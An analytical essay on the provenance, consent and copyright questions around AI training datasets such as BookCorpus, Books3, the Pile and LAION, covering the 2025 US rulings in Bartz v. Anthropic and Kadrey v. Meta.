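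Zhu and colleagues described BookCorpus in a few sentences and six summary statistics, and called its contents "free books written by yet unpublished authors". For years, researchers who used the dataset had little other documentation. Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote its first datasheet in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. By then the Toronto group had stopped distributing the files and was telling visitors to collect their own from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent got the original files through a security flaw in the group's website and reported the flaw.

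Their word and sentence counts matched the published figures exactly, so they almost certainly had the right files. They found at most 7,185 different books, because 2,930 titles appeared more than once, usually in more than one genre folder. Six books appeared five times each. 98 files were empty, and 655 were shorter than the supposed minimum of 20,000 words. Romance made up 26 percent of the collection, compared with 16 percent of Smashwords as a whole.

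Many books carried copyright notices, which the scraping program copied along with the story. A sentence stating that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" occurs 111 times. Another, which describes the book as free but forbids copying it, occurs 109 times. A request that readers who had not bought the book go back to Smashwords and buy their own copy occurs 788 times. Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing BookCorpus violated the restrictions on many of the books, though they leave the legal details to copyright experts. Their counts only roughly indicate how many books were restricted, since duplicates inflate them and they would miss notices worded differently. Authors have copyright even without a notice, so the notices matter more as evidence of what authors wanted. Anyone who opened a few of the files could have come across one.

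No author had consented, and Bandy and Vincent found no sign that anyone had told the authors about the project or that an ethics board had looked at it. When a journalist told some of them in 2016, they were surprised. The datasheet gives the number of authors as about 3,490, but its calculation transposes two digits in the number of books; with the correct number, the same method gives about 3,200. Many authors had included an email address in their books for readers. Writing to them would have been tedious but possible, whereas it would hardly have been possible to contact everyone whose work appeared in a crawl of three billion pages.

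Authors who later decided to charge for their books could not stop them from being distributed free in the dataset either. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the books to current listings on Smashwords, and 406 of those now had a price. Buying all 406 would have cost $1,182.21, or about three dollars each.

### How a citation replaced the question

OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus in 2018. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced the model, gives a sensible technical reason for the choice. A model can learn how distant parts of a text relate only if the text is long and in order, and a common alternative of similar size had its sentences shuffled. The paper describes the data as "over 7,000 unique unpublished books". The published count was 11,038, so someone at OpenAI had evidently noticed the duplicates. In 2015, the books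 had been described as the work of "yet unpublished authors". The GPT paper called the books themselves unpublished, although all of them had been published on Smashwords, so a reader might have pictured manuscripts that their authors had handed over.

Google's BERT, which followed a few months later, was trained on 800 million words of BookCorpus and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The BERT paper identifies the novels by the dataset's name, a word count and a citation. Bandy and Vincent mention a list of more than thirty language models that researchers trained or adjusted on the same books.

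Citing a dataset is good practice because it gives credit and tells readers which data lie behind a score. It normally also lets them look up how researchers obtained the data, but citations of BookCorpus led to the few sentences from 2015, which mention neither permission nor the notices. Each new paper made BookCorpus seem more normal to use without adding to what people knew about it. Teams that cited it didn't have to fill in a form or write to anyone, and reviewers could see that respectable groups had used it before. We can't tell from the papers whether individual researchers wondered about the novelists.

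### WebText, C4 and two unexplained book collections

In 2019, OpenAI scraped its own dataset, WebText, to train GPT-2. Its researchers wanted pages that people had found worth reading, so they collected links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three "karma", roughly three net votes in favour. Reddit's users, unlike ImageNet's paid voters, were unpaid and weren't voting to build a dataset. The researchers started with 45 million links and, after extracting the text, removing duplicates and leaving out Wikipedia, had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. The GPT-2 paper describes the method and gives the dataset's size. OpenAI kept the dataset private, but others used the description to build their own versions.

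Google took the opposite approach to disclosure later that year with C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which it made for its T5 model. It started with Common Crawl's text for April 2019 and applied published rules, such as keeping only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, deleting any three-sentence passage that had already appeared, and dropping every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. About 750 gigabytes remained, nearly nineteen times the size of WebText. Google released the code, so anyone with enough computing power could rebuild the dataset and criticise it. Baack cites a finding that the obscenity list also removed harmless pages from LGBT communities. Another rule, meant to remove boilerplate, deleted lines containing phrases such as "terms of use" and "privacy policy", including some in which site owners had set out their conditions.

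*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper on GPT-3, lists five sources of training text. The sizes are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and the last column gives each source's share of the text that the model saw in training.

| Source | Tokens | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% |
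| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

Baack writes that more than 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. That is true of the full collection, but Common Crawl's share in training was 60 percent because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it favoured.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains the web text fairly well. OpenAI used 41 monthly batches of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019 and reduced them from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, partly by training a program to recognise pages that resembled WebText and other sources the company trusted. WebText2 came from running the Reddit scrape for longer. The paper describes Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora". It does not name a website, give the number of titles, or cite an earlier dataset.

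Books1 was too large to be just a fresh copy of BookCorpus, which rules out one innocent explanation for it. English text usually has about three words for every four tokens, so Books1 held roughly nine billion words. All the free books that Bandy and Vincent found on Smashwords in April 2021 came to 1.77 billion words, and the adult titles their search left out could hardly make up the difference. People have also used the name "Books1" for a later imitation of BookCorpus, but that is a different collection. Together, Books1 and Books2 held around fifty times as many words as the original BookCorpus.

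### From a small copy to a large one

The sequence began on a small scale, when Zhu and colleagues copied free novels for an academic project about films. Few people would have expected the copying to affect anyone's livelihood. Google and Samsung were among the project's funders, so even then the work was not purely academic.

GPT then beat the previous best systems on nine of the twelve tasks its makers tried, and BERT did so on eleven tasks. Neither result showed that the novels in particular were responsible. The best evidence on that is in the T5 paper, whose researchers trained otherwise identical models on different collections. On one reading test, a model trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus answered about 51 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with about 26 percent for a model trained on C4. The researchers noted that much of that test came from fiction. Anyone who read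 the paper could therefore see that books were valuable for some purposes.

Researchers then began to reuse these datasets routinely, partly for convenience and partly because, as in DARPA's tests, teams needed the same data to compare their results. BigScience, a research collaboration of 2021 and 2022, set out to build a more open dataset than the big companies had. Despite doubts about Common Crawl, it included a filtered version because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models, according to a passage Baack quotes.

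Finally, the success of the small copy became a reason to make a larger one. The GPT-2 paper argues for the largest and most varied dataset possible because earlier models had mostly learned from a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. OpenAI then used WebText to help decide which pages of Common Crawl were good enough for GPT-3. This last step is the least certain for books, because OpenAI published no reasons for using Books1 and Books2 and might have copied books without any precedent. But BookCorpus had made it ordinary for a paper to list thousands of novels as training data without mentioning the novelists. Later in 2020, independent programmers who wanted to match GPT-3 built the Pile, an openly published collection that included Books3, a much larger set of pirated books.

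## The case for open collection and the release of Books3

Many of the people who collected data without asking also gave it away, and they had serious reasons to. When everyone has the same data, outsiders can check published results and examine what a model may have learned in training. They can also build their own models without joining a rich company. Nobody outside OpenAI could do any of this with the books used to train GPT-3, because the company had neither released nor identified them.

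### Sharing as the engine of progress

The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes recent progress in machine learning less to neural networks than to researchers sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing for the best score on a public task. DARPA's tests of the 1980s already had shared data and scores. The change since then, according to Donoho, is that repeating someone else's work now takes almost no effort. A researcher can fetch another team's data and code with one line of programming, rerun the experiment within minutes, change something, and post a better score for others to start from. In earlier decades, researchers who tried to repeat published results kept running into undocumented steps, so they learned to distrust each other's claims.

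Donoho then considers cases where one of the habits is missing. Teams in the million-dollar Netflix challenge had common data and a score but didn't generally share code, so outsiders couldn't build on the winning methods. In much clinical research, only a few accredited people see the patients' records, so there is no common dataset to compete on. Medical researchers accept this limit to protect patients, but it suggests that asking permission from everyone whose words or face appear in a web crawl would slow researchers considerably.

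Donoho's evidence is mostly history and decades of personal observation. Nobody can test his claim that other techniques would have done about as well as neural networks if companies had invested as much in them. His evidence from CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, is stronger. Its entrants had been sharing and improving their methods since 1994, long before Google DeepMind won.

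He wants access to be "permissionless", meaning that a researcher can download a dataset without applying to its makers. The makers may or may not have had permission to collect the data. TIMIT, for example, was widely shared in speech research, and its speakers had all agreed to be recorded reading in a booth. The argument for sharing data therefore supports copying without asking only if researchers can't get some important kinds of data any other way. Books are the best candidate for such data. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), most developers of language models regard large book collections as essential, and the overwhelming majority of books are not in the public domain.

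### The making of Books3

After GPT-3 came out in 2020, Shawn Presser, an independent programmer who was unemployed at the time, decided with a few friends to try to recreate it. Wired's *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever* reports that he suspected OpenAI of having used a shadow library such as LibGen, and went looking for something similar. A web search led him to The Eye, a group that archives data. It was hosting links to books from Bibliotik, a private tracker (a members-only site where people share files by torrent, downloading pieces of each file from one another's computers).

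Presser converted the ebooks to plain text with a script by the late activist Aaron Swartz. This produced about 196,000 books, by writers including Stephen King, Margaret Atwood and Zadie Smith. The collection had some 27 times as many different titles as BookCorpus, and the whole job took a week. The Eye agreed to host it, and it went online in October 2020. Presser called it Books3 because OpenAI had called its collections Books1 and Books2. According to *Revealed*, Alex Reisner's 2023 article in The Atlantic, Presser wanted to give independent developers "OpenAI-grade training data".

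Using a shadow library would have shocked few academics. Swartz had campaigned against paywalls that keep people from reading research they helped to fund (Schneier 2026, *AI and the Corporate Capture of Knowledge*). Greenhalgh found at least eight of his own articles in LibGen and didn't really mind, because he would like anyone to be able to read them (*thoughts on academic labor, digital labor, intellectual property, and generative AI*). The novelist V. V. Ganeshananthan felt violated when she found pirated copies of her work, but an acquaintance then told her that readers in Sri Lanka might depend on them (Lit Hub, *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy*). To people who thought this way, a free library for independent researchers would have looked like more of the same. But unlike most academics, many of the writers in Books3 lived on sales of their work. Greenhalgh also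 doesn't want AI companies using the articles he is happy for readers to pirate.

Presser told Wired that people who want Books3 deleted are choosing a world in which "only billion-dollar corporations" can make large language models. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who specialises in scraping, agreed that unclear law favours the biggest companies, because they can afford to litigate for years and small organisations can't. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for authors who were suing Meta and OpenAI, replied that a lawsuit could stop the big companies too, if the authors won.

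Presser is right that deleting the public copy does nothing about private ones. But rich companies could also use Books3 for free, and both Meta and Bloomberg trained models on it. They also had far more computing power than Presser's friends did. Even Donoho, who thinks openness will win in the end, concedes that training the largest models costs far more than any university laboratory can spend. So Books3 gave small developers a dataset they had lacked, but it did little to close the gap between them and large companies.

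The argument that open release allows outside inspection is stronger. Researchers who wanted to know how much of particular books a model had memorised could work directly from the files. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) lists the Books3 locations of titles such as *Slaughterhouse-Five* and *Charlotte's Web*. Reisner extracted authors and titles from the raw text and built a database in which writers could look themselves up, which no writer could do for Books2. Critics learned much of what they know about Books3 because Presser released it and said where it came from.

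### What the Pile's makers counted as permission

Some of Presser's collaborators later founded EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that included Books3 in the Pile. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 825 gibibytes in 22 components. Books3 made up 12 percent of the text a model would see in training, the third largest share. The group wanted Books3 because books are long and coherent, the same reason OpenAI had given for using BookCorpus.

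They also estimated how much GPT-3 would have gained from training on each component. For Books3 the gain was close to zero, which they expected, since GPT-3 had already learned from similar text. This fits Presser's guess about OpenAI's books, but training on a large collection of ordinary books from any source would have led to the same result.

Unlike OpenAI, Gao and colleagues published a table of what permission they thought they had. They assessed each component in three ways:

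- Data is public if it is "freely and readily available on the internet". This rules out anything behind a paywall, however easy the paywall is to get around, and anything that people can get but not easily, "e.g. through a torrent or on the dark web".
- Data complies with terms of service if the researchers obtained and used it in a way that the site hosting it allows.
- Data has authorial consent if the authors agreed to its use, or if a reasonable person in their position could not assume that nobody would use it for purposes such as research.

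They said they would count unclear cases as lacking consent. They marked all 22 components as public, 17 as complying with the host's terms, and 12 as having the writers' consent. The last column of the table below gives each group's total share of the training text.

| Marks received | Components | Share of training text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Twelve, including biomedical papers, court opinions, patents and Wikipedia | 46% |
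| Public and host's terms | Common Crawl extract, GitHub, Project Gutenberg, Hacker News, Enron emails | 29% |
| Public only | Books3, OpenWebText2, OpenSubtitles, BookCorpus2, YouTube subtitles | 25% |

So by their own account, more than half of the text a model would be trained on came from people who had not agreed to it. In some cases, such as Project Gutenberg, this hardly matters, because most of the authors are dead and their books are out of copyright. The Enron emails are more awkward, because the US government collected them in a criminal investigation and, as Gao and colleagues note, the people who wrote them never had a chance to refuse.

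Books3 doesn't fit the definition of public, because its contents came from a members-only torrent site. The Eye had since put them on an ordinary website, where Presser found them with a search engine. But if that made them public, then any book becomes public once someone leaks it widely enough, and excluding torrents has no effect, since somebody can always repost what they downloaded. The rule about paywalls is a bigger problem for Books3, because people have to pay for a novel sold in a shop, and a pirated copy is a way around paying.

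The test about terms of service doesn't work well for Books3 either. Gao and colleagues write that their use of it was consistent with the host's terms, but they left that box empty in the table. They explain that the claim is somewhat misleading because the host had no right to post the books. They were right to leave it empty, because complying with the terms of a site that distributes books without permission doesn't show what the writers or publishers wanted.

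The first column is about whether researchers could get the material, the second is about the host, and only the third is about the people who wrote it. None covers whether the copying was lawful, which the paper discusses separately. In the third column, Gao and colleagues said plainly that the writers whose books were in Books3 had not agreed. OpenAI had never said this about the books it used.

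### Documenting instead of removing

Gao and colleagues found that a quarter of the training text failed two of their three tests, but they kept it. They thought it best to "document rather than eliminate" troubling material, because text unsuitable for one purpose may be fine for another, and whoever trains a model is best placed to judge. They released code for rebuilding the Pile with any component left out.

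This makes sense for offensive language. A company building a chatbot for children and a researcher studying hate speech need different data, and both benefit from knowing what is in it. It works less well for consent, because the person who decides whether to leave out Books3 is the one who wants to train on it, and the novelist who objects isn't consulted. The choice is also crude, because the team lacked the information to tell which texts were in copyright and could only offer whole components. That made little difference for Books3, which *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) describes as "almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works".

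Gao and colleagues dropped the record of the US Congress because it contained a large amount of extremely racist material, and fan fiction because other sources were easier to obtain. They also dropped Literotica, a site for erotic stories, after scraping and processing it, partly because of its racial stereotypes and partly because it needed more care than they had given the rest of the data. They don't list a lack of permission among their reasons.

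### The argument that the copies already circulate

Five components had neither the host's permission nor the authors'. Gao and colleagues further argued that including them did not cause "significantly increased harm beyond that which has already been done" by the datasets' earlier publication, because the datasets were already in wide use and particular files were hard to identify in the Pile after processing.

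The facts only partly support this. OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles from 2016, had been circulating for years. But the paper acknowledges that the team made the YouTube subtitles dataset itself. The team also made OpenWebText2 and BookCorpus2, although other people had made smaller versions. Books3 had been online for less than three months when the Pile came out on 1 January 2021, and Presser is one of the paper's authors. The team was therefore partly responsible for the earlier publication that had supposedly already done the harm.

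The *Datasheet* is also unconvincing when it states that the Pile's contents have been heavily processed and that none of the copyrighted text is there in its original form. Gao and colleagues list Books3 among the components they used with minimal preprocessing. Presser had turned ebooks into plain text, which a person can still read from beginning to end. If files are hard to identify, that mainly hurts authors trying to find out whether their books are included.

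If the copies really are everywhere, though, one more download does little harm, and a student who wants to measure how much a model has memorised has a decent excuse. But the harm adds up when everybody uses the same excuse. The Eye could say that the books were already in circulation because Bibliotik's members had shared them. Presser could say the same of The Eye's copy, EleutherAI of Presser's, and a company of EleutherAI's. Each of them also makes the books easier to get, which strengthens the excuse for the next. If each reuse adds a tenth to the harm done so far, which few people would call significant, ten reuses in a row multiply the original harm by about 2.6.

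The harm may also change in kind when companies, and not just readers, use pirated books. A reader who downloads a pirated novel might otherwise have bought it, but a company that trains on 196,000 books can sell a product that writes, which is a harm to authors that piracy by readers had not caused. In the interview with Lit Hub, Reisner similarly described piracy as having shifted from helping individuals to helping corporations profit.

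Later events partly support both sides. Books3 became harder to find after The Eye took it down in 2023 in response to a complaint, so a dataset's availability depends partly on its hosts. But *YuLan* (2024), which describes a language model, still listed Books3 among the model's training data in June 2024. People had kept copies, as Gao and colleagues would have predicted.

Repeated use also changed how researchers described the dataset. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about another open collection, describes the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, including Books3, as having "known provenance". That is accurate, and known provenance is much better than unknown, but the known source of Books3 was a pirate site.

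### LAION and the release of links

Volunteers at LAION, a non-profit organisation, built an open dataset of captioned images, much as EleutherAI had built one of text. In 2021 OpenAI had released CLIP, a model that judges how well a caption fits an image, but kept the 400 million captioned images it was trained on. Google had a private set of 6.6 billion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) complained in *LAION-5B* that research was concentrated in a few industrial laboratories, and that this limited transparency and slowed progress. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher in Germany, had helped to found LAION so that large companies would not be the only ones with such data. According to *LAION Roars*, the volunteers assembled the dataset for roughly $10,000.

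They started with Common Crawl's metadata and picked out images with "alt-text", the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. They downloaded the images and used CLIP to turn each image and each description into a list of numbers, $u$ and $v$. They then measured how closely the two pointed in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

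A score of 1 means the image and text vectors point in exactly the same direction. The team kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26, which reduced about 50 billion images to 5.85 billion. ImageNet's makers had paid people to check whether pictures matched their labels, but this team used a program.

LAION published a list of web addresses, descriptions and scores, without the pictures. Some corpus linguists had distributed lists of pages in the same way to avoid handing out copies. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites, and LAION supplied a program that could fetch them all in a week on ten machines. This gives owners slightly more control than the Pile did, because deleting a picture from its site prevents later users of the list from downloading it there, though people who have already downloaded it still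 have it. LAION also copied the images itself to score them, but says it did not keep them.

Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged in their datasheet that nobody had notified the people in the pictures. They reasoned that the crawl had followed each site's robots.txt, and "thus users consent to their sites being crawled", but admitted that people in a photograph might not have agreed to its being uploaded. Robots.txt is no better evidence of consent for photographs than it was for text. The University of Washington's human-subjects office told the team that the project needed no review, because the data was public and the researchers did not intervene with anyone. Stanford had said much the same about the café footage.

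LAION succeeded as a demonstration of what open data can do. The team trained a large version of CLIP on about two billion of its English pairs, and it labelled 75.2 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, against 75.6 percent for OpenAI's original. Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had found pornography and hateful stereotypes in an earlier release, and LAION responded with better tags for such material. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts that people outside the project discovered links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and that LAION later removed 2,236 links. Outsiders could not have examined Google's private dataset in this way.

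### Data laundering

In the autumn of 2022 the writer and programmer Andy Baio accused companies of "data laundering" by leaving data collection, and sometimes training, to universities and non-profits. This "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. He also wrote that copyright infringement is harder to argue if somebody collected the data for non-commercial purposes. *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos* (Willison, 2022) describes one case, in which Meta had apparently trained a video generator on ten million preview clips scraped from Shutterstock, a stock footage company, together with 2.3 billion of LAION's image links.

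In LAION's defence, its volunteers wanted to break the companies' hold on data, and their paper advises against using the dataset in any finished product. But the charge is about what companies gained, so it can be true even if every volunteer meant well. LAION also released its list under a licence that permits commercial use, so the advice wasn't binding. One of its two sponsors was Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on parts of the dataset. A company therefore helped to fund a research dataset and then built a product with it, though this doesn't prove that Stability AI paid for the data to escape liability.

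A second reply is that companies don't need help from non-profits. OpenAI and Google had scraped hundreds of millions of captioned images before LAION existed, and would presumably have carried on. So non-profits weren't necessary, though Google still used LAION's data for Imagen, one of its image generators. The reply also ignores who is responsible for the copying. Gao and colleagues defended the Pile's legality partly by arguing that their use was non-commercial and not for profit. A company that trains on the Pile can't say that, but it can say that it used a published research dataset. Common Crawl had likewise left its users to work out whether their use was lawful.

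EleutherAI and LAION could have limited who used their data by making people sign an agreement, as Liberman's committee had done in 1989. The *Datasheet* says that the Pile has no access restrictions. Restrictions might have shut out the small companies that Presser hoped to help. The groups chose openness, which had real benefits but left them with no say over who used the data.

In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its language model. *LLaMA* (2023) says that the developers used only data that was "publicly available, and compatible with open sourcing". Books3 and Project Gutenberg together supplied 4.5 percent of the training text, or about 63 billion tokens, and the model was trained on both roughly twice. The paper describes Books3 as a section of the Pile, "a publicly available dataset for training large language models". EleutherAI's table had also recorded that authors had not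 consented, but Meta's description repeated only that the data was public. Meta had still disclosed more than OpenAI had. Authors sued Meta over Books3 that year, and by the time Wired wrote about the dataset, the company had stopped disclosing what it trained newer versions of the model on.

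## The case that copyright law lets machines read

When authors sued Meta over Books3 in 2023, the company argued that it had not needed their permission. Many researchers and lawyers agree. They point out that copyright covers expression, such as a writer's particular words or a photographer's particular picture, but not facts, ideas or style. A novelist can stop other people from selling copies of her novel, but not from writing their own novel about a governess who marries her employer. On this view, a company that trains a model on a million novels takes only the patterns of English prose, which nobody owns, and it owes the novelists nothing as long as the model doesn't output copies of their novels.

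A person can read a library novel without copying it, but a computer has to copy a book to process it. A team that trains a model makes several copies, and a copyright owner can normally forbid copying. People who defend training therefore need a rule that excuses these copies, and in the United States that rule is fair use.

### The four factors and Google Books

American judges decide fair use by weighing four factors, which a law firm's summary, Klehr Harrison's *Delaware federal court rejects an AI company's fair use defense*, gives in plain words. They come to this:

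- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Since a Supreme Court ruling on a rap parody in 1994, judges have mostly asked whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original.
- The nature of the work. A novel gets more protection than a list of facts.
- How much the copier took, compared with the whole work.
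- What the copying does to the work's value or its potential market.

Judges have no formula for combining the fair use factors. A copier can take an entire work for profit and still win if the purpose is different enough and the owner loses few sales. The copier also has to prove the defence, and normally finds out whether it applies only after somebody has sued.

Machine learning researchers relied most on *Authors Guild v. Google*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking their authors. People could search the full text, but for books in copyright they saw only snippets of about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently blocked some passages so that nobody could piece together a whole book. Judge Pierre Leval, who had introduced the term "transformative" in a 1990 article, wrote for the court that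 this was fair use. He reasoned that Google had copied every word to tell people which books contained the words they searched for, and that a few scattered snippets were no substitute for buying the book.

The Google Books ruling meant that a profitable company could copy millions of whole books without permission, as long as it didn't give the public the books themselves. Gao and colleagues cited the ruling to defend the Pile. But Google scanned books that libraries held lawfully. Its search engine also pointed readers to those books, whereas a model trained on novels can write prose that people read instead of the novels.

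### Scholars on machines that read

Legal scholars had begun working out a general principle before the ruling. Matthew Sag argued in 2009 that copyright is about communicating expression to people, so copying that never communicates it to anyone, which he called "nonexpressive use," should normally be lawful. A plagiarism checker, for example, has to copy whole essays, but nobody reads the copies for their prose.

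In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), James Grimmelmann observed that judges had arrived, almost by accident, at a rule under which reading by humans can infringe copyright but reading by robots doesn't. The paper is more a diagnosis of this rule than a defence, though it is often quoted as support. The rule makes some sense, because authors write for people, but he thought it had odd consequences as machines did more of the reading, and that it left humans in a surprisingly marginal place in copyright law.

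In *Fair Learning* (2021), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that copyright law should generally allow training. They wanted judges to ask why the copier wants the work. A team that trains a self-driving car on street photographs wants the car to recognise stop signs, and the photographer doesn't own what a stop sign looks like. Lemley and Casey think copying should usually be fair use when the copier wants the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. They add that wider access to data would make systems safer and less biased. They also argue that training sets contain so many works, with so many owners, that licensing them all isn't feasible. If the law required permission, they say, nobody would build the system, so the owners wouldn't be paid.

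Lemley and Casey saw that their principle is weaker when a program is supposed to learn from the expression itself. They wrote that the question becomes much tougher if, for example, someone trains a program on Ariana Grande's recordings so that it can produce songs in her style. Language models are somewhere in between. They pick up grammar and facts from novels, but companies also want them to write well, and training on good writing helps with that. Lemley co-wrote the article before he represented Meta in its dispute with the authors.

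Models mostly don't reproduce their training text, so the claim that they republish nothing is roughly true of the average novel, but it is false of some famous ones. Researchers who worked from the Books3 files reported in 2025 that the largest models had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, almost entirely.

### Exceptions for data analysis in Europe and Japan

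Other legislatures addressed the matter themselves instead of leaving it to judges. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive included two text and data mining exceptions, which let people copy works for automated analysis under certain conditions. Japan's current rule took effect the same year.

| Rule | Who may copy | Conditions | Can owners opt out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives, for scientific research | Lawful access to the work; secure storage of copies | No |
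| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, including companies | Lawful access; copies kept only as long as the analysis needs them | Yes, in machine-readable form if the work is online |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone, including companies | The purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the expression in the work; no unreasonable harm to the owner's interests | No |

The Japanese rule comes close to writing Sag's principle into statute. Article 4 is more of a compromise, because a company can copy without asking but has to stop if the owner objects in the required way. It also requires lawful access, which is hard to claim for a novel from a shadow library. Critics argue that European legislators in 2019 were thinking of researchers counting words, not of products that generate text. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, so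 by then legislators seem to have assumed that the exception could cover training.

The best-known test of the European rules involves LAION, the volunteer group that published billions of links to captioned images. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in the dataset and sued. LAION had downloaded the picture to check whether it matched its description. It came from a stock photo agency's website, whose terms of use forbade automated programs. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim. The judges held that making the dataset was scientific research because LAION gave it away to people who wanted to study models, even if companies used it too. An appeal court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025. It also held that a sentence of ordinary English in a website's terms had not been a machine-readable objection in 2021, when LAION made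 the copy.

Kneschke's agency had refused permission in plain language, but the court held that the refusal didn't count because a program of the time could not be expected to understand it. The ruling covers only the copying needed to build a dataset, not the training of a model.

European judges disagree about what a trained model contains. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it does not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, which users could retrieve with simple prompts, and that the data mining exception did not cover this memorisation.

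### Bartz v. Anthropic

American judges first ruled on training a large language model in June 2025, in a case three authors had brought against Anthropic. The *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California begins by describing how Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, then bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned them. The pirated books numbered more than seven million and included Books3, according to the Authors Guild's *Mixed decision in Anthropic AI case*.

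Judge William Alsup treated these acts separately. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces his summary, in which he found that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones and had not shared the digital copies. But the company "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library".

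On training, Alsup largely accepted the argument that machines may read. He wrote that Anthropic's models had learned from books to "turn a hard corner and create something different", a phrase that Schwabe's *Use of copyrighted works for AI training purposes* quotes. The law firm Finnegan points out that the authors never alleged that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. This helped Anthropic, and a case about a model that had memorised a novel could go differently.

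Alsup distinguished Anthropic's library from Google Books. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Google had worked from authorised copies and put each scan to a further fair use. Anthropic had no authorised copies to start from, and it kept some pirated books even after deciding never to train on them.

Lawyers disagree on what may be the ruling's most important point, whether a company can lawfully train on a pirated book that it doesn't keep. Schwabe says the holding covers lawfully acquired works, while White & Case's *Using Books to Train AI is Fair Use* says it covers training on millions of pirated ones. Alsup's summary refers only to "the books at issue". Elsewhere in the order, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even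 if the copier uses the book once and discards it. This was a strong hint, but he left the question undecided, adding that the case did not have to turn on that rule.

Judge Alsup wrote that a market for training licences might develop, but that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. The Authors Guild objected that he had dismissed the loss of licence fees and that such a market already existed. Every fair use deprives the owner of a fee that the copier could have paid, so if judges always counted that loss, no fair use defence would ever succeed. But the loss becomes less hypothetical once companies are signing licences.

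### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same court, also ruled for the AI company, but his reasoning was much less favourable to the industry. According to Midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta first tried to license books, then gave up and downloaded them from shadow libraries, and thirteen authors sued.

Chhabria thought the training was highly transformative, so the plaintiffs needed to win decisively on market harm, according to Sookman (2025) in *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*. They argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta's copying had cost them licence fees. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. Nobody had got Llama to produce more than about fifty words from any of their books.

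Chhabria then set out the argument the authors should have made. A company can use a model to produce endless books that compete with the ones the model learned from, without copying a sentence of them. Lawyers call this market dilution. Chhabria doubted that it would hurt famous writers much, but thought it could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*. Chhabria expected plaintiffs with better evidence of market dilution to win often, and suggested that training on copyrighted works will be illegal in most cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) notes that this last remark is not binding.

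Alsup had rejected the same idea, holding that competition from new books that don't infringe is not a harm that copyright prevents, according to Fenwick's *Reproduction of books to train LLMs is fair use*. He compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria thought this was a bad comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless books in a fraction of the time a writer needs.

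It is hard to say who is legally right. Fair use has usually been about whether a copy replaces the original, and a new detective story doesn't replace a particular old one in the way a pirated copy does. But the statute requires judges to consider how a use affects the work's market, and filling that market with cheap substitutes plainly affects it. Much depends on evidence that nobody had in 2025. According to Mass Law Blog, future plaintiffs would have to prove that the defendant's own model can write full-length books in their genre, that these books reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiffs' books. Meta had data showing that Llama's release did not affect the thirteen authors' sales.

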